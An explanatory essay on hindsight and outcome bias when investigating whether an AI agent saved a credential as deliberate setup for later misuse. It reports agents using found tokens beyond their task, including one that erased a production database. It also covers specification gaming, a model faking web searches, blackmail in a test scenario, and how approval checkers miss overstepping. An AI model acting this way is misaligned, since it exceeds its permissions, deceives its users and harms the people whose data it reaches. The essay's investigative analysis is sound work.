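# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging what an AI agent's earlier approved steps were for

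## An approved step, its later use and the question of purpose

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to run commands, read and write files, send messages and call other programs. Most current agents run on a large language model and work in a cycle. The model proposes an action, the action is approved, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Approval can come from a person, a second model that checks the action, or a person's standing permission. An approved step is an action that had this approval when the agent took it.

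Sometimes the result of an approved step later serves an end that nobody approved. Investigators then have to decide what the step was for, already knowing how things turned out. Psychologists have documented two ways this knowledge distorts judgment. Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in experiments published in 1975, leads people who know an event happened to see it as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated, leads people to judge a decision as better or worse because of its result, even when the decider had the same information either way.

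In a hypothetical case, a software company has an agent move its nightly backups to a new server. The agent needs an access token, which works like a password for the company's cloud storage. It writes the token into a notes file that every later run of the agent (one pass through one task from start to finish) can read, and the write passes review. Eleven days later, another run, whose task is to speed up a slow sales report, gets a permission error, finds the token in the notes and uses it to open customer records unrelated to the report. The second run clearly went outside its task, but it is much harder to tell whether the first run saved the token to make that possible.

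### What an approval covers

Designs differ in how far they separate the parts of the cycle. Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed an open agency model that separates them almost completely. Generative models receive goals as prompts and produce many alternative plans. Other models critique the plans and help select one, which task-bound agents carry out in small increments, under schedules and budgets. Drexler contrasts this with a single opaque agent that holds its goals and plans internally, possibly in secret.

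An open agency would help someone investigating the token case, because it keeps a written plan separate from the act. But the critic still judges whether a proposed step helps with the current task, and saving the token does help, since the backups run every night and will need it again. The critic would approve the step for that use even if it would also be useful later for something illicit, so the approval would look the same whatever had produced the proposal.

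Products in wide use give the approver less information than that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker model that stands in for the human approver in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each run leaves a transcript, a stored record of its tool calls and usually of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls from what the checker receives, so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. The checker therefore passes or blocks actions without seeing the agent's stated reasons for them. File writes inside the project directory skip the checker because people can review them later through version control. If the notes file was in that directory, the saved token would have been "approved" only by a general rule about file writes, and nobody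 would have looked at this one.

Human approvers do not check very carefully either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual review, so a careful engineer on a live system might well do better. The same page reports that when Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. People object far more often when they can see what a series of steps is leading to, which a prompt for a single step does not show them.

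Approval also has a scope, and checkers misread it. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent. The sample is small, but investigators can make the same error. Whoever approved saving the token did not approve using it on customer records, so the second run's conduct needs its own explanation.

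### Four explanations of the saved token

Deliberate setup means that the first run chose to save the token because of the later use it would make possible. This is a demanding hypothesis, because it requires that the run in some way took account of later runs and what the token would let them do, and that it would not have saved the token otherwise.

On a second reading, the token was useful for the task in hand and would have been useful for many other purposes. The next run that repairs the backups will need it, and a note saves everyone the trouble of issuing another. On this reading, the sales-report run opportunistically reused a token it found available, whatever the token was made for. Similar reuse has happened in real cases. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses,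 ran into a credential problem in April 2026. The agent found a token for the firm's cloud hosting in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the volume that stored the production database.

The agent may also have saved the token by accident. If it pasted the full output of a setup command into the notes to record its work, and the output happened to include the token, then neither the agent nor the reviewer chose to save the token, and there is no purpose to find. The investigator can only ask why the agent pasted so much.

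The last possibility is a habit learned in training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model does and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The scoring can reward things its designers never meant to reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models on coding and non-coding tasks and found that all of them at times satisfied the letter of a specification while missing its point, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate substantially. In its safety evaluations of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists among deceptive behaviours an earlier model's use of a calculator tool to avoid citations. Jayjader, a commenter on a web forum, quotes a passage in which OpenAI traces this behaviour, seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking, to a training bug that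 rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model did sums in the browser tool while behaving as if it had searched. Someone who read one such transcript without knowing about the bug might suspect a scheme to fool the user, though the more basic cause was a faulty reward. An agent that has learned in the same way to record every credential it finds will save them even on tasks where they are of no use to anyone.

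A trained habit can closely resemble deliberate setup. If the training environments let notes persist from one episode to the next, and runs that found working credentials in those notes scored higher, training would favour saving tokens because later runs could use them, even though no single run chose to save one for that purpose. Saving a token out of this habit is not deliberate setup, which requires a choice at the time. The distinction may not matter to an engineer who has to stop the behaviour, but it matters a good deal to anyone who has to say whether the model was planning something.

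Anthropic's engineers sort the causes of dangerous actions differently, into overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection (instructions an attacker has planted in something the agent reads), and misaligned models that pursue goals of their own. Their example of overeagerness, an agent that uses a credential it happened to find, matches the sales-report run almost exactly. Prompt injection would complicate the backup run. If a planted instruction told the agent to save the token, saving it was setup, but the purpose was the attacker's.

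### Purpose, foreseeability and the quality of the approval

Once the customer records are open, people tend to confuse three questions about the token: what it was saved for, whether anyone should have foreseen the misuse, and whether the reviewer was right to approve saving it. Each question needs different evidence.

The purpose of the save depends on why the agent chose it at the time. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a workable test, taken from Ward and colleagues, in which an agent brings about an outcome intentionally if the outcome is the reason it chose its course over an alternative. The test is to ask whether the agent would have made the same choice if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Here, that means supposing that every later run could open the customer records without the token. If the backup run would still have saved the token because the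 backups needed it, access to the records was not the reason for saving it. If the run would not have saved it, access was the reason. The test concerns behaviour, not what goes on inside the model. But behaviour is only evidence of intention, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) stresses, since an agent acting at random could do the same thing by chance.

In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm. The test is *ex ante*, based on what could be known before the result, and does not depend on the agent's purpose. Any security engineer would recognise a plain-text password in a file that every run reads as a hazard, and the hazard is the same whether the agent put it there deliberately, for convenience or through careless pasting.

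Whether the approval was a good decision depends on what the reviewer could see and what harm refusing would have done. If the prompt showed only that the agent was adding a line to its notes, approving it may have been reasonable, and the fault lies with whoever designed the prompt. If the token was visible but due to expire within the hour, approval may have been a sound decision about a foreseeable but minor risk. If the token was visible and permanent and gave access to all of the company's storage, approving it was a poor decision, and would have been just as poor if no later run had used the notes.

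After a breach, people usually move from concluding that the reviewer should have foreseen it to concluding that the agent meant it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry about a mistake in the opposite direction in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. Writing about the official inquiries into a security incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, they argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour and overlook the design environment and management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. The article is advocacy, and an inquiry can examine both the model and the company, but the reasoning also applies to the token. Finding that the backup run saved the token as deliberate setup would not excuse the people who left a permanent credential within its reach, and finding that those people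 were careless would not be evidence of what the run was doing.

### How much the later use shows

The later use is some evidence of setup, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how much. In its odds form the rule reads:

*odds of setup after the evidence = odds of setup before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is. Here the two explanations are setup and everything else, so runs in which the step is explained by ordinary usefulness, accident or habit all count as "ordinary".

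Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of runs that handle such a token are setup runs, so the odds are 1 to 99. A setup run saves the token in its notes in 90% of cases and an ordinary run in 30%. Once the token is saved, a later run uses it outside its task in only 60% of the setup cases, since the plan can fail or the token can expire, and in 10% of the ordinary ones. The probability that the token is both saved and later misused is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for a setup run and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for an ordinary run, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18. The odds of a setup run therefore become 18 to 99, a probability of 18/117, or about 15%.

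So setup is still by far the less likely explanation, even though the evidence is eighteen times more likely if the step was setup.

| Out of 1,000 runs | Setup runs | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 990 |
| Token saved | 9 | 297 |
| Token saved and later misused | about 5 | about 30 |
| The same, if ordinary later misuse is 40% | about 5 | about 119 |

About 35 runs show this pattern, and about 30 of them are innocent. An easy mistake is to consider only the 54% chance that a setup run would show the pattern, and to ignore both the 3% chance that an innocent run would show it and the number of innocent runs, 990.

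The last row of the table changes only one assumption. If later runs use whatever tokens they find in 40% of the ordinary cases, the likelihood ratio drops to 0.54 / 0.12 = 4.5 and the probability of setup to about 4%. That rate of use most deserves measuring, and there is some reason to think it is not small. One entry in Anthropic's log of its own incidents concerns an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching systematically through configuration files for other tokens. The more readily agents use credentials they come across, the weaker the misuse of any one credential is as evidence against the run that left it there.

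The prior matters as much. If it is 10% instead of 1%, the original ratio of 18 gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of setup. Nobody has a good estimate of the prior. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not currently see misaligned agents with goals of their own in practice, but a developer's remark about its own models can support only a low prior, not a specific number.

Even when investigators know that a suspicious pattern appears in most cases of setup, they often don't know how often it appears in innocent cases, which is the lower half of the likelihood ratio. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why this matters. Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk where the correct label of every run was known, planted faults in clean runs and asked an AI judge to find them. The judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged,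 and so could not be detected from it, the judge still flagged between 34% and 76%. It flagged 45% of the faults that did not spoil the task's outcome, but this was only 4.8 percentage points above its rate on the clean runs from which the faulty ones were made. It must therefore have flagged about 40% of those clean runs, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.1 and makes it very weak evidence of a fault.

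### Searching backwards from a bad result

The calculation assumed that the investigators had settled on the pattern, a saved token, before they looked. In practice they usually start from the breach and read back through everything the agents did, looking for anything that could have led to it. Suppose the agents took 2,000 approved steps in the weeks before the breach, and that each innocent step has a 1 in 200 chance of looking like preparation to someone who knows about the breach. Even if none of the steps was setup, the search will turn up about ten suspicious ones on average, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 10,000. Investigators are therefore almost as likely to find a suspicious step when there was no setup as when there was. The likelihood ratio of finding one is close to 1, so the probability of setup barely changes.

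*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers watched chimpanzees sign all day and noted the most impressive combinations, most famously Washoe's "water bird" on first seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The enthusiasm collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the answers. The comparison is fair to the anecdotal part of the AI literature, but a full count is much easier now because agents leave complete transcripts, while the chimpanzees' trainers mostly left notes.

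Collections of incidents have the same problem when cases are included because they surprised someone. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, gathered 3.39 million posts from the social network X, using search terms that included expressions of shock and fear. Automated screening cut these to 183,420 and then to 895 with credible evidence, which covered 698 separate incidents. To avoid over-reading, their scoring prompt instructed the model to treat doubtful cases as mundane error, and 516 of the 698 got the lowest score that counted. But the method cannot count the unremarkable runs in which an agent did the same thing and nobody took a screenshot. The 698 incidents can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but they are a poor basis for the prior in a case like the token's.

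The remedy is to define the pattern first and then look for it in all runs, including those that ended well. Anthropic came closer to this when it investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, a feature defined in advance, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. If 3% of ordinary runs showed the token pattern, a collection of that size would hold about 14 million innocent examples of it.

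Knowledge of the bad ending can also affect how a reviewer reads a single run. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two AI judges with access to the working environment checked the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had received a false warning from an earlier screening. It scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. One example can't show how often this happens, but the judge deferred to the warning even though it had confirmed the correct facts. An investigator who starts from a breach has also received a warning, and because that warning is true, it is harder to set aside.

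Backward search is still useful for finding candidates, but to confirm them, investigators need evidence they did not use to choose them.

### Testing the step once it has been found

An investigator can start with the transcript. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) urge developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators, since an incident can result from how a developer built and trained the agent, the conditions it met, or its own errors in understanding and decision-making. They emphasise the chain of thought, which in one evaluation of an OpenAI agent showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite the finding that punishing a model for such reasoning during training can lead it to hide the behaviour. If the backup run wrote that it planned to use the token on customer records, that would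 be strong evidence of that purpose, since ordinary runs hardly ever write such sentences. The absence of such a sentence would be only weak evidence against it.

A model's stated reason may not be what caused its action. A model's output also varies between runs, so one transcript shows only one of many possible outputs. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore used resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing it, to see whether its action changes. In their scenario, models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They collected 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each of four models and resampled 100 times at each sentence of the reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often blackmail followed. Sentences that laid out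 a plan had more effect. The scenario was artificial, but the result is a reason for caution about judging an agent guilty or innocent by its own account of its motives.

Investigators can test the token case by resampling. They go back to the moment before the backup run first handled the token and edit the transcript so that the token opens only the backup folder. They then run the model a hundred times from there and a hundred times from the unedited version. If it saves the narrow token as often as the broad one, access to the customer records was probably not why it saved the token. If it saves the narrow token much less often, the wider access mattered to the choice, and setup becomes a serious possibility. Anthropic, which used resampling on its own incidents, cautions that edited transcripts never reproduce the original environment perfectly, and that a run restarted midway may continue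 what the earlier transcript had begun. The second problem is a reason to restart as early as the records allow.

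## Fischhoff's 1975 experiments on knowing the outcome

Anyone who rereads the backup run's transcript after the breach already knows about the customer records. The experimental study of people in that position began with *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003). Fischhoff asked how learning an outcome changes people's judgment of what came before it, and whether they notice the change.

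### One story with four endings

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a real event they were unlikely to know about. One passage, from a history book, described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It covered Gurkha raids, a failed attempt to stop them by exchanging land, British commanders used to fighting on plains, and officers who learned caution only after sharp reverses. It left out who won. The other passages concerned a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

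Each passage had four possible endings. For the Gurkha war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff randomly divided the readers into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the others also read a sentence presenting a different ending as what had happened, so three of those four groups were told something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending in light of the passage and rated how relevant each fact in it had been to the outcome.

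Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, and those who also read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The British did win, but false endings also raised the estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff ran the design six times with different passages and classes, which allowed 24 comparisons of this kind. In all 24, students rated an ending as more probable when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only 2.1% of the students who learned an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

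Fischhoff also expressed the rise as a likelihood ratio, dividing the odds that informed students gave an ending by the odds that uninformed students gave it. The ratio averaged about 2, ranged from 1.2 to 3.5, and tended to be larger for endings that had seemed unlikely. If the same held for a security reviewer who would have put the risk of the token's misuse at 10% beforehand, a ratio of 2 would raise the estimate to about 18%, and a ratio of 3.5 would raise it to 28%. Serious breaches usually seem unlikely beforehand, so the reviewer's estimate may be closer to 28%.

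### Trying to set the ending aside

In the second experiment, 80 other students read the same passages, each with an ending, and Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. If they had succeeded, their answers would have matched those of the uninformed students in the first experiment. Instead they gave the reported ending a higher probability in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. This was not significantly different from the 10.8 points in the first experiment. The students either did not notice how the ending had affected their judgment or could not undo the effect.

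In the third experiment, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed higher probabilities for it than those who had not in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. The guesses about others were close to what students in the earlier experiments had said for themselves, so people seem to have guessed what others would think by asking what they themselves would have thought. Someone who reviews the approval of the saved token has the same task, and is likely to assume the approver had a suspicion that seems natural only once the breach is known.

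Knowing the outcome also affects memory. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An approver who recalls doubting the token may therefore be sincere but wrong, so it is worth having approvers write down their doubts at the time.

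### Which earlier facts seemed to matter

The relevance ratings bear most directly on what a step was for. The table shows how 80 students in five groups rated three facts about the Gurkha war on a scale of one to seven.

| Fact in the passage | No ending given | Told the British won | Told the Gurkhas won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
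| The enemy was hard even to find in the mountains | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
| The campaign began in November 1814 and went badly | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |

The groups were small, so any single rating is noisy. But in all six runs of the experiment, how relevant students rated particular facts depended significantly on the ending they had read. The average rating for a whole passage hardly changed, so an ending made some facts look more important and others less. Fischhoff cites Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, on the same effect in intelligence work: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

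Students who tried to disregard the ending could not undo this either. Those told to ignore a British victory thought they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution without knowing the ending, while those told to ignore a Gurkha victory thought they would have seen that it hardly mattered. In the first experiment, students who knew an ending also said they relied less on the passage and more on outside knowledge, and in the third they gave more reasons for their answers. Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened helps people know where to look for reasons.

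The students judged how events would turn out, not anyone's motives, so applying this to an agent's log is an inference. Still, a reviewer who wants to know what a step was for has to choose which steps need explaining, which is a judgment of relevance. Suppose the backup run saved the token and also skipped a check that the copied files were intact. A reviewer who knows that a later run opened customer records will focus on the token. If the backups had turned out to be corrupt, the same reviewer would focus on the skipped check and might never think about the token. In both cases, the step they focused on would seem to have stood out all along.

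The reviewer is right to call the token relevant, because it did matter to the breach. But the reviewer then wrongly concludes that saving it must have looked odd at the time, and looks for a motive to explain that. In terms of the earlier calculation, the reviewer underestimates how often ordinary runs save tokens, which makes the save look like stronger evidence of setup than it is.

Investigators could measure the effect on themselves by giving one group of reviewers only the backup run's transcript, a second the transcript with the breach, and a third the transcript with some other ending, then comparing the steps each group marks. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used this design with doctors, who discussed a real case that ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident, depending on the group. The effect might be smaller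 for professional investigators than for Fischhoff's students, because the professionals have more time and skill and can read the full log. It could also be larger, because they have far more facts to choose from.

### Why the outcome changes the judgment

Psychologists now divide hindsight bias into three components, according to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016): memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), a sense of inevitability ("It had to happen") and a sense of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). These can change in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's recall of their expectations moved towards the outcome they learned, while their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it had been went down. So an approver's memory could be distorted even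 if the approver sincerely says that nobody could have seen the breach coming.

The sense of inevitability seems the most dangerous of the three for judgments of purpose, though none of these experiments tested this. If every step appears to lead to the breach, it is easy to think the agent took each one to bring it about.

Fischhoff proposed that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about an event, so they can't return to their earlier view. Other accounts describe how people reconstruct an earlier judgment they can't recall. People may start from the known answer and adjust too little, or they may mainly remember facts that fit it. These accounts suit experiments in which people try to remember a number they gave. For events, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) explain in *Hindsight Bias* that researchers rely more on sense-making. In this account, people look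 for a causal story that leads to the outcome, and a good story makes the outcome seem likely.

An experiment by Yopchick and Kim, described by Bernstein and colleagues, supports the causal account. Participants read about an invented battle, learned who had won, and estimated what someone who did not know the result would expect. Those who also read that the winners had better discipline showed hindsight bias. Those who instead read an irrelevant fact, that the winners had started the battle by marching west, did not. When the better-disciplined side lost, the bias reversed. So an outcome makes an earlier fact look significant only if that fact could have helped to cause it, as a password left in a shared file could.

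People may also want to see the past in a particular way. Someone who approved a bad step may prefer to think that nobody could have predicted the result, and someone who had no part in it may enjoy believing they knew all along. Fischhoff noted that the second belief is flattering, but he favoured assimilation as the explanation, which doesn't require such a motive.

Some researchers doubt that the bias is wholly an error. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues found that it also appeared when people learned facts about other objects in the same domain, and that their estimates for new objects improved. That looks like a side effect of learning, and updating on an outcome can be entirely rational. Part of the effect may also come from how people understand the question. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*,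 participants who knew an outcome estimated its probability twice, first from hindsight and then from foresight. Their average estimate fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight effect. They could set the outcome aside much better than Fischhoff's students, perhaps because answering both questions made the difference clear.

As a simple precaution, incident reviewers could therefore ask separately how likely the misuse looks now and how likely it looked at the time. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. Blank and colleagues add that imagining other outcomes has sometimes reduced the bias, but usually only with a lot of effort.

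### Replications and meta-analyses

Fischhoff's groups mostly had about twenty students or fewer, but Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, also found the bias when they repeated his second experiment as closely as they could with 890 people. Their average effect was *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. At that size, there is about a 66% chance that a randomly chosen person who knows the ending will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Chen's team also repeated a 1977 experiment on prospective judgments with 608 people. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the effect in that replication as 0.40.

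In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered, direct Brazilian replication of the second experiment with 431 people. They found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the outcome, and concluded that the original has low replicability. But an exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons found a small positive effect, *d* = 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37. Because that interval excludes zero, the study is better evidence for a weak effect than for none.

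Both teams replicated the same experiment, but Seda and colleagues had half as many participants, drew them from a different population and added measures of depressive symptoms, which were unrelated to the bias. None of these differences clearly explains the gap between 0.60 and 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the atlas entry for Fischhoff's paper, lists one successful replication and two failures, one by Seda and colleagues and one by Pinto in 2024. But the sentence it quotes from Pinto appears almost word for word in Seda and colleagues' abstract, and both studies concern depressive symptoms, so they probably report the same data. If so, there is one success and one failure, and the success has the larger sample.

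Meta-analyses give a figure in between. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35 if the groups are equal in size. The effect varied with people's familiarity with the task and the type of outcome information, and general-knowledge questions could make it unusually large. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average *d* of 0.39 across 95 studies, twelve of them unpublished. At a *d* of 0.39, someone who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time.

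In an incident review, then, hindsight will usually shift a reviewer's judgment moderately and will seldom create a suspicion where there was none. A moderate shift is enough to matter in close cases, and averaging a panel's views will not remove it if every member knows about the breach.

### Language models that see later data

Investigators also use language models to read transcripts, and a model that sees the whole record can show hindsight bias too. Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*. According to Nakayashiki's summary in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), language models' judgments shifted in a hindsight-sensitive way when the models saw a patient's complete timeline. Nakayashiki also cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues, which repeated a psychological experiment on legal responsibility with language models and found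 much larger hindsight effects than in people.

Later knowledge can also get into the text that a model reads. Developers often test diagnostic models on cases rewritten from hospital discharge notes, whose writers already knew the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four models several versions of the same emergency cases. The models picked the right diagnosis out of 50 categories 25.4% of the time when they read a reconstruction of what staff knew when the patient arrived, 39.7% when they read a summary in the style of the usual tests, and 45.3% when they read the discharge history. Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered every score by three to five points but did not narrow the gap between them.

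The gap is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival record leaves out the bedside conversation, where doctors may have learned some of the same facts. The models were also small by current standards. Even so, the result looks like Fischhoff's relevance finding in written records. Someone who knows the diagnosis decides which symptoms are worth recording, and a reader can infer the diagnosis from that selection. An incident report written after a breach probably has the same flaw. If a summary of the backup run mentions the token and leaves out thirty routine commands, cutting the sentence about the customer records will not make it neutral, so a human or AI judge needs the original transcript.

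Facts chosen in hindsight can still be the right ones. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) took 33 medical cases in which a model had gathered evidence step by step and inserted, after the first step, the fact that had ranked most important in hindsight. It reports that 48.5% of the diagnoses were then correct, against 3.0% with a comparison fact. The comparison facts were not matched for how much information they carried, so some of the difference is to be expected. But the result shows why reading backward is so persuasive, since it often finds the fact that explains the outcome. Finding that fact afterward doesn't show whether anyone could have picked it out earlier.

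Later data can also make a model look better at forecasting than it is. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) asked models to predict which drug targets would be taken forward for a disease. Their scores rose when they could consult a current database, because it already listed the later clinical trial for most of the correct answers. Without such leaks, the models did about as well as a simple forecast from past trials. An AI judge that seems to detect setup in old incidents could be succeeding for the same reason, if the files it reads include the investigation's findings.

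Telling a model to ignore what happened later, as Fischhoff told his students, was a poor substitute for not knowing in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which compared models given that instruction with models that did not know the result of a forecasting question. With a transcript, it is better to cut it off at the step in question and give it to a fresh copy of the model. If the judge needs the full record, investigators can check which evidence it cites. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) labelled each piece of evidence with a random four-character code, so that evaluators could tell when a model cited an item from after the decision. That catches only open citation, and knowing about the breach could still influence which earlier steps the judge finds suspicious.

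Cutting the transcript also fails if the model learned about the incident in training, because it may recognise the company, the agent and the token from the opening lines. Investigators of a well-known case therefore need a model whose training data ends before the breach became public.

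## Baron and Hershey's experiments on judging a decision by its result

Fischhoff's students misjudged how likely an event had been. A reviewer who gets the likelihood right can still wrongly mark down a sound approval because it ended badly. Suppose the reviewer accepts that saving the token carried a 2% risk of misuse when it was approved, and that this risk was reasonable. Learning of the breach should not then change the verdict on the approval. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether knowing the outcome of a decision changes people's verdicts on it.

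### The physician's choice

In their first experiment, twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One was about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version and the man died in the other. The students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

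Every student rated both versions, with other cases in between. The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the pairs, the failed one higher in 9.3%, and both the same in the rest. Many of them remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

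Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher. An incident reviewer who sincerely says they ignored the breach may be wrong in the same way.

### How outcome bias differs from hindsight bias

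A result can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decider knew. If a log records only that someone approved the token, the breach makes it somewhat more likely that the approver overlooked a visible warning. Baron and Hershey call what only the decider knew "actor information". They removed it by giving the students everything the decider knew, including the probabilities. Because the risk of death was fixed at 8%, the patient's death could not show that the operation had been riskier than it seemed.

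Hindsight bias changes how probable people think an event was, which can then distort their verdict on the decision. Baron and Hershey looked for a second effect, in which the result changes the verdict even though the probability stays the same. The two effects can add up in an ordinary incident review, when the reviewer overestimates the risk the approver took and would judge the approval too harshly even with a correct estimate.

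If the log stores the exact prompt that the approver saw, the investigator has nearly all the approver's information, and the breach is almost no help in judging whether approving was sensible. It can still be weak evidence of the agent's purpose. Baron and Hershey remark that an outcome is no evidence of what a decider wanted, which is true of an operation whose result depends on chance. But a run that saves a token so that later runs can open customer records makes it more likely that they will, so the breach is some evidence that the token was saved for that purpose.

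### Gambles and a stranger's luck

The third experiment used choices about money, with a fair roulette wheel deciding every result, because students might suspect that a physician knows things a short description leaves out. Forty students rated the choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the gamble, the students rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing.

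The ratings also depended on what the man could have won. When he took the sure $200, his decision received an average rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Someone who refuses an agent's request may likewise gain or lose credit depending on what later happens to people who allowed similar requests.

Baron and Hershey thought that a result might draw attention to the arguments it seems to confirm, much as knowing the ending changed which facts Fischhoff's students found relevant. In two experiments, they asked students to rate how important the arguments for and against each choice were. Students rated the favourable arguments as more important after a good result when they judged physicians' decisions to operate and gambles the decider had taken. The result had no clear effect on ratings for patients' decisions, medical tests or forgone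 gambles, so attention explains at most part of the bias.

The result of one decision also biased predictions of the physician's future competence. In the fourth experiment, 29 students made these predictions on a 100-point scale, knowing that other staff had carried out the procedure. Good results raised the predictions by a small amount, 3.4 points on average, even though the analysis left out students who thought results should count.

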